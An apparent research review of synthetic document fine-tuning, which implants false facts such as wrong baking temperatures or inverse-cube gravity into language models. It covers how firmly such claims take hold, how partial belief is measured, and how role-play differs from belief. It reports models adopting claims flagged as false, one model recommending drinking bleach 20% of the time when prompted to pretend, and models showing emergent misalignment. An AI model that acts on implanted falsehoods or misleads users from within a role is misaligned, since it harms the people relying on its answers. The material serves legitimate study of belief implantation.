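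Bayes' rule fits the document experiments fairly well. Belief in a plausible claim gets close to its ceiling early, while belief in an implausible one keeps rising with more text. Bayes' rule also explains why variety in the documents would matter mainly for egregious claims. A second copy of a newspaper article adds no evidence, so reading 2,000 documents 20 times provides no more evidence than reading them once. That may be enough for a claim about golf but too little for one that contradicts a schoolbook.

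### An experiment that seems to disagree

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* concludes that beliefs with very high or very low priors shift more than beliefs in the middle. The post describes fine-tuning two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, on three false claims: the bad cake advice, the claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographical location.

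For each claim, a truth probe then estimated each model's belief in 60 other statements. Of these, 20 should become more likely if the claim is true, 20 were their negations and 20 were unrelated. In the first group, statements with lower priors tended to rise more, with an average rank correlation of −0.67 between prior and shift. Among the negations, those with higher priors tended to fall more (−0.39). The unrelated statements showed no systematic trend.

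Much of the disagreement arises because the post measures how much a model's belief in related statements changes, while Slocum and colleagues measure how firmly a model ends up holding the implanted claim itself. In the Bayesian example, the odds of both claims grow by a factor of 500, but the implausible claim still ends up well short of certainty. The post's figures for the three implanted claims are compatible with this.

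| Implanted claim | Documents | 3B model, before → after | 8B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake advice | 40,000 | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Mathematics depends on location | 80,000 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 |
| New dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 |

In both models, the cake claim had the lowest prior and also ended lowest. But it had the fewest documents too, so these six pairs of numbers are weak evidence about the effect of priors.

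Some of the movement may be a general blurring of the line between true and false. In the 8B model trained on the mathematics claim, the average probe score for plainly true statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, fell from 0.90 to 0.70. Such blurring would make confident beliefs look unstable on any topic. However, the unrelated statements showed no trend, which suggests that blurring is not the full explanation. The experiment also does not measure resistance to challenge, because nobody argued with the models or asked them to critique the claims.

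All three claims in the post came from a list of "egregiously false" facts, but the probe gave the dwarf planet claim a score of 0.94 in the 3B model before any training. Astronomers do announce new objects, so the claim presumably resembled ordinary news. Measuring the model's prior belief in a claim is therefore more reliable than relying on a researcher's label.

### Why gradient training need not follow Bayes' rule

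Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent, which only makes the model better at predicting the training text. It doesn't calculate a likelihood ratio or otherwise account for whether the text is good evidence for anything.

A toy model with a single adjustable number z shows how Bayesian updating and gradient descent can differ. The model's probability for a claim is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z is the log odds. In Bayesian updating, every independent document of the same strength adds the same amount to z. Under gradient descent with the usual prediction loss, each document adds η(1 − p), where η is the step size, so a document changes z more when p is lower.

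With η = 0.1, a claim that starts at a probability of 0.3 needs about 2,050 documents to reach 0.995. A claim that starts at 0.001 needs about 2,110, only 3% more. A Bayesian would need about twice as many documents for the less plausible claim as for the other. The low prior adds so few documents in the toy model because nearly all the training happens when the claim is already close to certain, where each document has hardly any effect.

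Researchers have directly observed real models departing from Bayes' rule. Sutradhar and Roger trained on the same kind of data at three learning rates, which control the step size. At the lowest rate, the model's belief in a claim rose only when the claim was in the prompt. At the two higher rates, the model also came to believe the claims when they were not in the prompt. Under Bayes' rule, which has no step size, the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion.

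Repetition can also increase uptake. In a variation on their main experiment, Slocum and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter instead of their usual rank-64 one, which tightly restricted the changes training could make to the model. Uptake was much lower than usual after one pass over the documents but high again after ten, although a Bayesian would have learned nothing new from the nine repeats.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models even come to believe claims after training on documents that flag those claims as false. As described earlier, it also made little difference whether SDF documents quoted well-known experts or nobody in particular, though a rational reader would normally give the experts more weight.

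The Bayesian account gets the broad pattern right, but the training can't actually work that way. The toy model does learn by gradient descent, but it predicts that a low prior should hardly matter after enough training, whereas some egregious claims remain fragile after 40,000 documents. The toy model also leaves out the rest of what a language model knows.

### Improbable claims and conflicting claims

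A comment in a forum discussion of *Negation Neglect* points out that pretraining also works by gradient descent, and it gives models strong beliefs about real events that were implausible beforehand. For example, bookmakers offered odds of 5,000 to 1 against Leicester City winning the English football league in 2016. The team won, and every later league table, interview and club history agrees that it did. A model can accept this result without giving up anything else it knows, but it would have to give up a great deal to accept inverse-cube gravity.

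A claim might therefore take hold weakly because it is *improbable* (the model assigns it a low prior) or because it *conflicts* with many other things the model has learned. Egregious claims usually have both properties, so neither the comparison between classes nor the regression on log-probability shows which one is responsible.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed the concept of *epistemic entrenchment* in the 1980s to describe how a rational agent should revise its beliefs when new information contradicts them. The agent has to give something up and usually has a choice about what. Entrenchment ranks its beliefs by how reluctant it should be to lose them, which depends on how useful they are in explanation and planning. This is different from probability, because Gärdenfors's agent is fully certain of everything it believes but would still give up some beliefs before others. A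 chemist may be equally certain of the color of a compound and of the atomic weight of oxygen, but changing the atomic weight would require revising far more of chemistry.

To believe that Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf, a model has to discard some sports news, but to believe in inverse-cube gravity, it has to discard the inverse-square law and then either the stable orbits of the planets or the mechanics that connects those orbits to the law. All of these are deeply entrenched. In Gärdenfors's theory, though, the agent always accepts the new information, and entrenchment only determines which old beliefs it gives up. Entrenchment can therefore explain why a model rejects a claim only if training can fail to dislodge the entrenched beliefs. This seems likely for gravity, since even 40,000 documents can't cover every fact that depends on it. The model could still use the facts they miss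 when someone asks it to find the error.

Ge and colleagues came closest to separating conflict from improbability. Their category facts included both specific and general ones. Changing "a British Shorthair is a kind of cat" to "a kind of dog" affects one breed, while changing "a cat is a kind of animal" to "a kind of plant" affects every breed of cat. The general changes had higher perplexity in all three models. They were also harder to make with direct editing in three of the four tests on GPT-2 models. With fine-tuning, they were no harder to make than the specific changes and may have been easier, judging by the statistics.

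This suggests that conflict doesn't obstruct fine-tuning, but the researchers tested only the model's next word. A model might complete "a cat is a kind of" with "plant" and still treat tabbies as animals. Conflict can weaken a claim only in tests that involve the conflicting beliefs.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* offers weak evidence in the other direction. In all three model families tested, false claims about mathematics and science spread less well than claims in most other domains. The study suggests that claims about an invented product are easily accepted because new products appear all the time, while mathematics and science are subject to stricter constraints. Conflict with existing knowledge would produce this pattern, but so would lower priors for the mathematical and scientific claims.

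Model size should help distinguish the two causes, since a larger model has learned more that could conflict with a false claim. Partly for this reason, Sutradhar and Roger expect that false claims may be harder to implant in more capable models. But when Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the claims took hold at least as well in the larger models as in the smaller ones. Only two of the six claims were egregious, though, and larger models may learn more from the same documents, which would offset any extra resistance.

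### An experiment to separate the two causes

It is hard to find real claims that conflict with much of what a model knows but don't also have low priors. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing the subject matter.

1. Use SDF to teach a model about a fictional island, including the fact that its main river flows north. In the *connected* version, fifty other facts depend on the direction of the river, such as where the port is and which villages flood. In the *isolated* version, the fifty other facts have nothing to do with the river.
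2. Adjust how often the documents state the river's direction until the model gives the contrary claim, that the river flows south, a prior of either 0.3 or 0.001. The connected version will probably need fewer explicit statements, because the other facts imply the direction too.
3. Implant the contrary claim with the same number and variety of documents in all four conditions. These documents should never mention the port, the villages or any of the other facts.
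4. Measure uptake with open questions, indirect reasoning and critique.

If improbability is the cause, claims with a prior of 0.001 should take hold less firmly than claims with a prior of 0.3, regardless of how many facts depend on the river. If conflict with other facts is the cause, claims should take hold less firmly on the islands where more facts depend on the river, even when the priors are equal, and especially under critique. Both causes could also contribute. The prior might affect how many documents a claim needs, while the connected facts affect whether the claim survives scrutiny.

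One island per condition would be weak evidence, because uptake could vary between claims. If the standard deviation between claims were about 0.25, twenty islands per condition would give a standard error of about 0.08 for the difference between two conditions, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.2 or more. Documents for the 80 contrary claims would cost $6,400 at the $80 per claim that Slocum and colleagues mostly paid, or about $1,300 with the cheapest model they priced. The documents that introduce the islands would cost extra.

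## What it means to believe a claim partly

A fine-tuned model believes an implausible claim less firmly than a plausible one, but "less firmly" can mean several things. The model may assign the claim a middling probability, give answers consistent with it only some of the time, use it only in some settings, or drop it once someone argues against it. Any of these could be called partial belief, and a model can show one without the others.

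### Four things to measure

| Quantity | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | The probability the model gives to the claim | Ask the model for a number, or take the probability it puts on the matching option of a multiple-choice question |
| Answer share | How often its answers follow the claim in one context | Ask the same questions many times and compute b(p, c) |
| Breadth | The share of contexts in which it uses the claim | Compute b(p, c) for each context and count those above some threshold, such as 0.5 |
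| Resistance | How well the claim survives counter-argument | Compare b(p, c) before and after a warning, a critique or a debate |

Credence is easy to confuse with answer share, but answer share also depends on a setting called temperature. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word and then picks one, and temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose a model gives "450°F" a probability of 0.6 and "350°F" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, so it answers 450°F about 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable word, so it answers 450°F every time, even though its credence is the same. When asked how sure it is, the model may give a number that differs from both its credence and its answer share.

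A belief can also be partial in breadth, meaning that someone uses it in only some of the situations where it applies. For example, a student may be certain of Ohm's law in a physics exam but never think of it when a fuse blows at home.

Resistance can also vary independently of credence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and nothing she hears about the last three tosses should change her mind. But a person may be nearly sure that a restaurant opens on Mondays because she once glanced at an old listing, and give up the belief as soon as a friend disagrees. The prompted models described earlier had high breadth and low resistance, since they used the claim in almost every kind of task but dropped it under the warning.

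Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, measured credence and choice separately in the same models. The beliefs were guesses about a user's tastes rather than implanted claims, but the method would suit both. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user gives a fixed weight to each of departure time, duration, number of stops and price. An ideal reasoner would start with a probability for each possible combination of tastes and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round.

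The researchers compared two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. One had learned to copy the ideal reasoner's recommendations, and the other had learned to predict the user's actual choices. They used probes to decode each version's probabilities for the user's tastes from its activations. They then used those probabilities to calculate each flight's expected utility, and compared the flight with the highest expected utility to the one the model recommended.

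| Training | Model's own choice matches the ideal reasoner | Choice computed from its decoded beliefs matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner's recommendations | 84% | 86% |
| User's actual choices | 69% | 78% |

The version trained on actual choices seems to have encoded information about the user that it didn't fully use. When the researchers overwrote the encoded beliefs with different ones, its recommendations matched the new beliefs only about as often as chance would predict (a balanced accuracy of 0.52, against 0.77 for the other version). Some of the gap in the table may instead come from the model misrepresenting the flights, which the formula represents exactly. Still, a low answer share evidently doesn't prove that a model's credence is low.

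### Two models with the same average

Suppose researchers test two models on the 450°F claim in ten contexts, such as oven code, recipe pages, exams and debates. Model A gives 450°F in 60% of its answers in every context. Model B always gives 450°F in six contexts and always gives 350°F in the other four. Averaged across the ten contexts, both models give 450°F 60% of the time.

Their variance doesn't distinguish them either. Score an answer 1 if it follows the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of such a score depends only on its average, m, and equals m(1 − m), which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. But the total has two parts:

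total variance = average of b(1 − b) over the contexts + variance of b between the contexts.

The average of b(1 − b) measures how unpredictable the answers are once the context is known. For model A, b is 0.6 in every context, so b(1 − b) averages 0.24 and the variance of b between contexts is zero. For model B, b is always 1 or 0, so b(1 − b) is zero in every context. Its b is 0.4 above the average of 0.6 in six contexts and 0.6 below it in four, so the variance between contexts is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24.

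| Model | Uptake in ten contexts | Within contexts | Between contexts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 in all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 1 in six, 0 in four | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.9 in six, 0.15 in four | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.24 |

One might expect model A's pattern from *graded belief*, which has a strength between full acceptance and full rejection. One would expect model B's from *compartmentalized belief*, in which incompatible claims each guide reasoning and action in different contexts. An average can't distinguish the two. A real model would probably look more like model C, for which slightly more than half the variance is between contexts.

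If a bakery asks model A the same question a hundred times and takes the majority answer, it will almost always get 450°F. Repeating the question doesn't help with model B, but the bakery can predict the answer if it knows the context.

Splitting the variance requires several answers per context. With one answer each, every context scores 0 or 1, and model A looks just like model B. With 20 answers each, chance would give model A a variance between contexts of only about 0.01. How finely researchers divide the contexts also matters. Suppose model A always answers 450°F to questions about sponge cakes and 350°F to questions about fruit cakes, and every context contains the same mixture of the two. Its uptake is then context-bound, but the researchers chose the wrong contexts. They can test for this by asking each question many times and checking whether its answers vary.

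The published error bars are of little help here. In Slocum and colleagues' results on practical tasks and indirect reasoning, they show how much scores vary from claim to claim, not how much one model's answers vary when it is asked again.

### What more documents and larger models add

Training on more documents raises scores, but some tests require more documents than others before scores are high. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, 10,000 were enough for high scores on open questions and on multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. Scores continued to rise on *context comparison*, a harder test in which the model reads full descriptions of the true and the false version and reasons about which is more likely. Models trained on 10,000 and 40,000 documents may therefore seem equally convinced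 when someone asks them about the subject, but differ when they see both versions side by side. For egregious claims, even 40,000 documents did not produce high scores on context comparison.

Slocum and colleagues tested models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models followed the implanted claims more often on multiple choice and context comparison, but size made little difference on open questions, where most scores were near the maximum. The researchers also fine-tuned three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using invented conversations because they could not train these models on plain documents. The largest of the three followed the claims most.

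The effect of model size is uncertain. The researchers developed their method on Llama 3 70B, which scored highest, so part of its advantage may come from tuning the method to that model. Gemma 3 models, and Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode off, sometimes scored about 20% lower on the two harder tests. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

In both experiments, models reach the maximum score on the easiest test first, and after that the test cannot show whether the belief has grown stronger. Researchers who want to compare two strongly implanted beliefs need a test that both models sometimes fail.

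### Longer reasoning and early commitment

Longer reasoning had little effect on the false claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, although one would expect more thought to further weaken a claim that a model held only weakly. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to think in up to 30 steps, to analyze the question in increasing depth, or to think as if it were spending anywhere from five seconds to a full working day on the question. They also forced its reasoning to an exact length by cutting it short or preventing the model from stopping. They tested lengths only up to the point where the model began to repeat itself.

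The claims held up on open questions in every class, including egregious claims. Longer reasoning did not help much on context comparison.

They then examined each *reasoning trace*, the text the model writes before its answer, and recorded which version the trace favored at the start and whether it later switched. It switched in at most 10% of cases. On egregious claims, the switches were mostly from the false version to the true one, and on more plausible claims they were mostly the other way. Reasoning thus rarely changes which version the model favors, but when it does, it tends to move the model towards whatever it would have found more plausible.

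An answer share of 0.6 might reflect hesitation, in which the model weighs both temperatures each time and narrowly settles on 450°F more often than not. Or it might reflect a mixture, in which about six traces in ten favor 450°F from the start and the rest favor 350°F. If 60% of traces end at 450°F and no more than 10% switch to it, at least 50% must have started there. The low rate of switching is therefore evidence for a mixture.

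A mixture of answers doesn't rule out graded belief, however. A language model continues its own text, so once it has written that 450°F is correct, it is likely to go on defending 450°F. The model could start with a credence of 0.6, pick a side at random in its first sentence and then stay with it.

Researchers could stop each trace just before the first sentence that favors a temperature and generate that sentence many times. If 450°F came up about 60% of the time for every question, the model would be drawing from a graded state. If it came up almost always for some questions and almost never for others, the temperature would depend on something in the question, as in model B.

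Slocum and colleagues also suggest a less interesting explanation for the stability: current training methods may not teach models to use extra reasoning to question what they already believe. If so, a reasoning trace in which the model never doubts the claim is weak evidence of how strongly it holds the claim. Later training might not develop this ability either, because doubting a firmly held fact may be of little use in most tasks.

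### The answers that scoring leaves out

The scores often omit the answers that would best reveal hesitation. Slocum and colleagues leave out answers that their judge labels ambiguous. This is reasonable for answers that are merely vague, but the judge's instructions also apply that label to answers that are informative about partial belief.

For practical tasks, the judge should label an answer ambiguous if the model seems uncertain, if the answer contains points both for and against one version, or if the judge is otherwise in doubt. The exception is an answer whose most important parts clearly fit one version. For open questions, an answer with invented details that fit neither version counts as ambiguous. If a model replied that most recipes say 350°F, professionals prefer 450°F, and 400°F is a sensible compromise, the judge would probably discard the answer as ambiguous.

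Suppose that model D answers a question 100 times. Of those answers, 30 give 450°F, 20 give 350°F, and 50 hedge. The judge removes the hedged answers, so b is 30/50, or 0.6. If this happens in every context, model D's figures are identical to model A's, including the split of the variance, even though half of model D's answers hedge and none of model A's do.

The solution is to report three shares, here 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. A second judge could then separate the ambiguous answers that avoid the subject from those that discuss both temperatures, since only the latter are evidence of an intermediate state.

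### A perfect score from pretending

So far the question has been how to interpret an intermediate score. A critique posted on a forum for AI safety researchers shows that a perfect score can be misleading too. Its author repeated the experiment of Wang and colleagues on a smaller scale by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents, three times over, which stated that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar content. (In fact, the sugar helps to preserve it.) The author then used the four measures that Wang and colleagues had proposed:

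- a multiple-choice question without the true answer among the options,
- a multiple-choice question with it,
- an open question,
- a choice between the true and false versions after some reasoning.

The fine-tuned model scored between about 50% and 80% on these four measures. The critic then gave the original model, which had no false training, a system prompt telling it to pretend the claim was true and answer accordingly. The original model scored 100% on all four. Adding a warning that it had been fine-tuned on something false, or a statement of the true fact, barely changed this. The original model also beat the fine-tuned model on every measure when the prompt left out the word "pretend" and instead stated the claim and gave ten examples of answers based on other absurd falsehoods.

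If these scores measured strength of belief, the model told to pretend would believe the claim more strongly than the model trained on it. The critic accepts that the measures can still work on models that nobody has tampered with, just as a pregnancy test is a good test even though someone can fool it by adding hormones to the sample. But researchers use these measures to choose between methods of implanting claims, and the critic points out that a method could score best by teaching the model to play along. Researchers couldn't tell from the measures that this had happened.

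The critic therefore designed a test in which a model that kept pretending would put users at risk. Chat models learn to avoid harming users, so a model that is only pretending to believe a claim should stop when a user is about to get hurt. The new claim was that bleach is a good sports drink, and the test questions came from imaginary users who planned to drink it undiluted. The critic expected the fine-tuned model to recommend bleach and the pretending model to refuse. Neither model recommended it often, and the pretending model did so more than the fine-tuned one, at 20%.

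That result is hard to interpret. The critic's main guess was that the bleach model needed more training, and one commenter noted that it had also done badly on the ordinary open questions. If the model never learned the claim, its refusal to recommend bleach can't be used to judge the test.

Slocum and colleagues later ran a similar comparison and found the contrast that the critic had hoped for. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, SDF models followed the subtle and before-cutoff false claims much more often than a model told to pretend did. This suggests that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend, at least for claims that aren't absurd.

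The two studies' results on scrutiny differ, though. The critic's model, which was told to pretend, still scored near 100% after the warning, but Slocum and colleagues found that an almost identical instruction worked badly once they also told the model to examine its own reasoning. Both models had received conflicting instructions, so small differences in wording may have determined which instruction each model followed. If so, the test measures obedience to instructions as much as belief.

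### In-between believing

There may sometimes be no fact about whether a model believes a claim beyond the facts about what it does. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a similar view about people since 2001. On his account, believing something means having a cluster of *dispositions*, or tendencies to behave, think and feel in certain ways under certain conditions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so when asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and be surprised to find none there.

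People usually have nearly all of the dispositions that go with a belief or almost none of them. But someone may have only some of them, or have them only in some situations. Schwitzgebel says that such a person is *in between* believing and not believing. One of his examples is a professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but whose snap judgments of her students consistently favor some races over others. If a man is calm at work and anxious at home, there is no further fact about whether he is really a calm person, and the same is true of whether she *really* believes that all races are equally intelligent.

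In-between believing differs from having a middling credence. When the professor argues that the races are equal, she has no doubts, and in the classroom the question doesn't occur to her. She isn't 60% sure in either setting. Schwitzgebel thinks a single degree of confidence cannot describe such cases, and the variance example illustrates the same point.

The account applies fairly easily to language models if we leave out the dispositions to feel something and keep the pattern of assertion, inference and action. The forum critic similarly holds that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a crisp belief that could be looked up.

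Model B is a clear case of in-between believing. In six contexts it has all the dispositions of someone who believes the 450°F claim, and in the other four it has none of them. A real model that calculates with the inverse-cube law of gravity but rejects it in a critique is in between for the same reason. Some philosophers would add that such a believer has separate fragments of belief, each active at different times, but Schwitzgebel's account doesn't require this.

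Whether a probability or "in between" better describes model A depends on its answers. A baker who is 60% confident in 450°F would act on her uncertainty, perhaps by testing the temperature on one small cake or checking the oven early. If model A recommended similar precautions, it would have the coherent dispositions of an agent that is 60% confident, and a probability would describe it well. But if it flatly asserts 450°F in six answers out of ten and 350°F in the other four, "in between" is a fair description, because it has an unstable tendency to act like a believer rather than the dispositions of an uncertain baker.

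Two models might both be in between believing and not believing the law of gravity, while one calculates the wrong orbit for a spacecraft and the other only gives the wrong formula in an exam. It is correct to describe both as in between rather than insist on a yes or no, but that description isn't enough to predict what either model will do next, so researchers still need to measure them.

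## Claims held only within a role or a pretence

A chat model asked to play Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth, then give the modern answer once the user ends the role-play. The pattern is repeatable, so it counts as context-bound uptake, but it isn't evidence that the model has conflicting views about astronomy. It is an example of *role-bound assertion*, which means asserting a claim only as part of a character, a pretence or some other frame.

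A model might also hold implanted claims only within a role. Fine-tuning could teach it to play someone who thinks cakes bake at 450°F without changing its own belief about the right temperature. This would explain why the model uses the claim in some contexts and rejects it in others.

### How a role differs from a lie and from a belief

A liar wants the listener to believe something that the liar doesn't. An actor who confesses to a murder on stage isn't lying, because the audience knows it is watching a play. Users of a fine-tuned model may not know that the model is playing a role, since training can put it in one that no prompt mentions. They can end up as badly misinformed as the victims of a lie, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

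A role also affects more of a model's reasoning than a lie does, because a lie leaves the rest of that reasoning unchanged. A model playing a Victorian physicist may reason from the physicist's theories, for instance by designing an experiment to measure the Earth's motion through the aether, the invisible substance that physicists once thought carried light. Tests of indirect reasoning can therefore miss a well-played role, even though they can detect a lie.

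In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman described something similar in people, which he called *acceptance in a context*. To accept a claim in this sense is to take it for granted when making a particular decision, whether or not one believes it. Someone planning a building project may budget for the highest cost estimate, because running out of money would be a disaster, but would use a lower figure when betting on the final cost. Bratman holds that belief doesn't change like this from one decision to the next, because it responds to evidence and not to what is prudent to assume.

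Another philosopher, Neil Van Leeuwen, offers a test for telling factual belief from attitudes that resemble it. A factual belief guides people in all practical settings, including when they are pretending. A child who serves mud as chocolate cake doesn't swallow it, because she still believes it is mud while she plays. She acts on the idea that it is cake only within the game. Van Leeuwen uses the test to argue that much religious conviction isn't factual belief. That conclusion is controversial, but the test doesn't depend on it.

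For a model that says cakes bake at 450°F, belief, lying and role-play predict different results.

| Test | Belief | Lie | Role-bound assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question inside the frame | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F |
| Reasoning that nobody will check, inside the frame | 450°F | 350°F | 450°F |
| A mistake inside the frame would hurt someone | 450°F | Depends on the liar's motive | 350°F |
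| Direct question outside the frame | 450°F | Depends on the liar's motive | 350°F |

The harm scenarios described earlier come close to Van Leeuwen's test. In those scenarios, the SDF models of Slocum and colleagues behaved more like believers than a model told to pretend did, at least for claims that weren't egregious.

If the frame is a prompt, researchers can delete it. But training may instead build the frame into the model's weights, leaving no prompt to delete. In that case, researchers can control the frame during training and see what remains of the claim afterwards.

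### Documents marked false and chats marked as pretence

Slocum and colleagues worried that a more capable model might notice that its training documents were fake, and ignore them or merely play along. They therefore gave the model increasingly obvious hints of this. In one version, every document opened with a statement that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. In another, each document included a statement that it was a fake from "Makebelievistan". In a third, each opened with a longer preamble that summarized the false story and identified which parts were untrue.

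These labels reduced uptake of egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognized that the contents were false. Labels in invented conversations had much the same effect, whether they appeared in the user's message or the assistant's reply. The result agrees with *Negation Neglect*, in which models also came to believe claims that their training documents flagged as false.

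Training a model on an explanation of SDF beforehand didn't protect it either. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explains SDF, then used SDF on it, and the model adopted the claims as usual.

It isn't clear why the labels affected only egregious claims. They may slightly weaken every claim, but plausible claims may need fewer documents than the training included. If 10,000 documents are enough to implant a claim about golf, a label that makes 40,000 documents half as effective won't lower the score.

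An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the assistant followed the implanted claim after a system prompt that described the false story, labelled it false, and told the model to pretend to the user that it was true. When they tested the model without the system prompt, it no longer followed the implanted claims, even the plausible ones. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective. It prevented uptake of egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on context comparison, but didn't completely block plausible claims.

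Training has to change something in the model, and the researchers hypothesize that if the model is pretending, the changes may go to whatever part handles role-play and leave the part that normally produces truthful answers unchanged. They inferred this from the model's answers and did not look inside the network for separate parts.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't need a role-playing part, is that the system prompt leaves little for training to change. Training changes the weights only to the extent that the model predicts the text badly. The assistant's replies should be easy to predict because the prompt already contains the false story and instructs the model to follow it. Under a similar prompt, the original Llama model gives the implanted answers to open questions.

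The longer disclaimer is some evidence against this, because it also summarized the false story and the documents still implanted the plausible claims. But a summary may not make a document as predictable as an instruction makes a reply. A cleaner comparison would use the same conversations with a system prompt that states the false story as fact and doesn't mention pretending. If uptake still disappeared when the prompt was removed, pretence would not be what prevents it.

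### Fifteen historical characters

The pretending experiment shows that training within a role can leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged, but it doesn't show how the model treats the claim while in the role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using fifteen historical characters. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as a check.

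For each character, a language model wrote two sets of 120 false statements on matching topics. The character would probably have accepted the *era-believed* statements, but would have rejected the *era-false* ones. One of Darwin's era-believed statements is that the aether transmits light waves. Since both sets are false, a difference in how a model treats them shows the influence of the role.

The simplest way to put a model in character was a system prompt describing the person's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge. *Persona fine-tuning* added training on 300 questions with answers in character. *Open Character Training* started from a short constitution that set out the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that followed the constitution over its own out-of-character answers, and then trained it on reflections about itself in the character's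 voice.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included models with *emergent misalignment* (broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training), which they had trained on bad medical advice. After this training, 6% of the Llama model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

The models adopted their assigned roles. After persona fine-tuning, the Llama model answered as the character in 98.4% of replies to questions about its identity, and a judge scored its worldview 86.8 out of 100 for staying in character. With only a system prompt, the figures were 100% and 59. The researchers then measured in three ways how seriously the models treated the false claims.

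- *Probe lift* is how far training raises a false statement's score on a truth probe. Sturgeon and colleagues set the scale for each model so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A lift of 0.05 is thus a twentieth of the distance from typical falsehood to typical truth.
- *Defence* is how often the model stands by a claim under challenge. The researchers inserted the claim into the conversation as the model's own first answer, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."
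- *Consistent inference* is how often the model reasons as if the claim were true when a later question depends on it. This test also begins with an answer that the researchers wrote for the model.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Claims in the behavioral tests | Probe lift | Defence | Consistent inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Era-believed | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | Era-believed | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
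| Emergent misalignment | 13 other categories | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning mostly taught the model to assert claims only within the role. The model spoke fluently as Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's errors when first challenged. After training, false claims believed in the character's era scored 0.43 on the probe's scale, while true statements the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. Most of that 0.43 was there before training, which raised the score by only 0.05. Old scientific theories are probably harder to recognize as false than the statements that define the bottom of the scale.

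A low defence rate could also mean that a model is playing its character accurately. Darwin's prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so backing down when experts disagree is in character. But after the same training, models defended 64.9% of the true statements that their characters would have accepted, so modesty can't be the main reason they gave up the false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues also note that the models often retracted a claim while continuing to speak as the character.

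The role did protect the character's errors somewhat, as the models defended only 0.5% of the era-false statements. Even a system prompt affected the truth probe selectively, lowering the scores of every kind of statement, including true ones, but those of era-believed statements least.

The model seems to represent what Darwin would have accepted separately from what is true. A second probe could tell era-believed from era-false statements 95.2% of the time, and its direction in the model's activations was almost exactly at right angles to that of the truth probe. This suggests that the truth probe was not simply detecting what the character would say.

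Open Character Training changed the model's beliefs more deeply. The model defended most of the era-believed claims, compared with 13.5% of the era-false ones. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B, which defended 41.6% of the era-believed claims and reasoned consistently from 53.8% of them.

The probe lift of +0.124 may not be comparable with the +0.05 for persona fine-tuning, because in one passage Sturgeon and colleagues describe it as the difference between the shifts in era-believed and era-false statements, which is not what the +0.05 measures. When they compared the two methods on that difference in a deeper layer, Open Character Training scored +0.201 and persona fine-tuning scored close to zero. The ranking of the two methods is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap in the table.

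More examples alone probably don't make a role this deep. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another Llama model on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, to match the amount of training used to produce emergent misalignment. The model defended only 3.3% of her era's false beliefs and reasoned consistently from 25.8% of them. This test covered a single character and used different training settings, but it suggests that the content of the examples matters more than their number.

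### What the misaligned models add

The misaligned models had the largest probe lift, and Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs in kind from role-play. They suggest that historical characters already exist in the model as roles, so persona fine-tuning only has to select one, while emergent misalignment may change associations that all the model's roles share. This explanation and the idea that a role absorbs the update are both hypotheses about how the model is organized, and the measurements don't test them directly.

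The comparison is also uneven because the misaligned models were tested on different claims. The +0.28 is an average for two kinds of statement, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The 56% and 82% come from 390 statements in thirteen categories, which include conspiracy theories and endorsements of crime but also plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". Nobody tested the misaligned models on claims about the aether, or the Darwin models on claims about atrocities.

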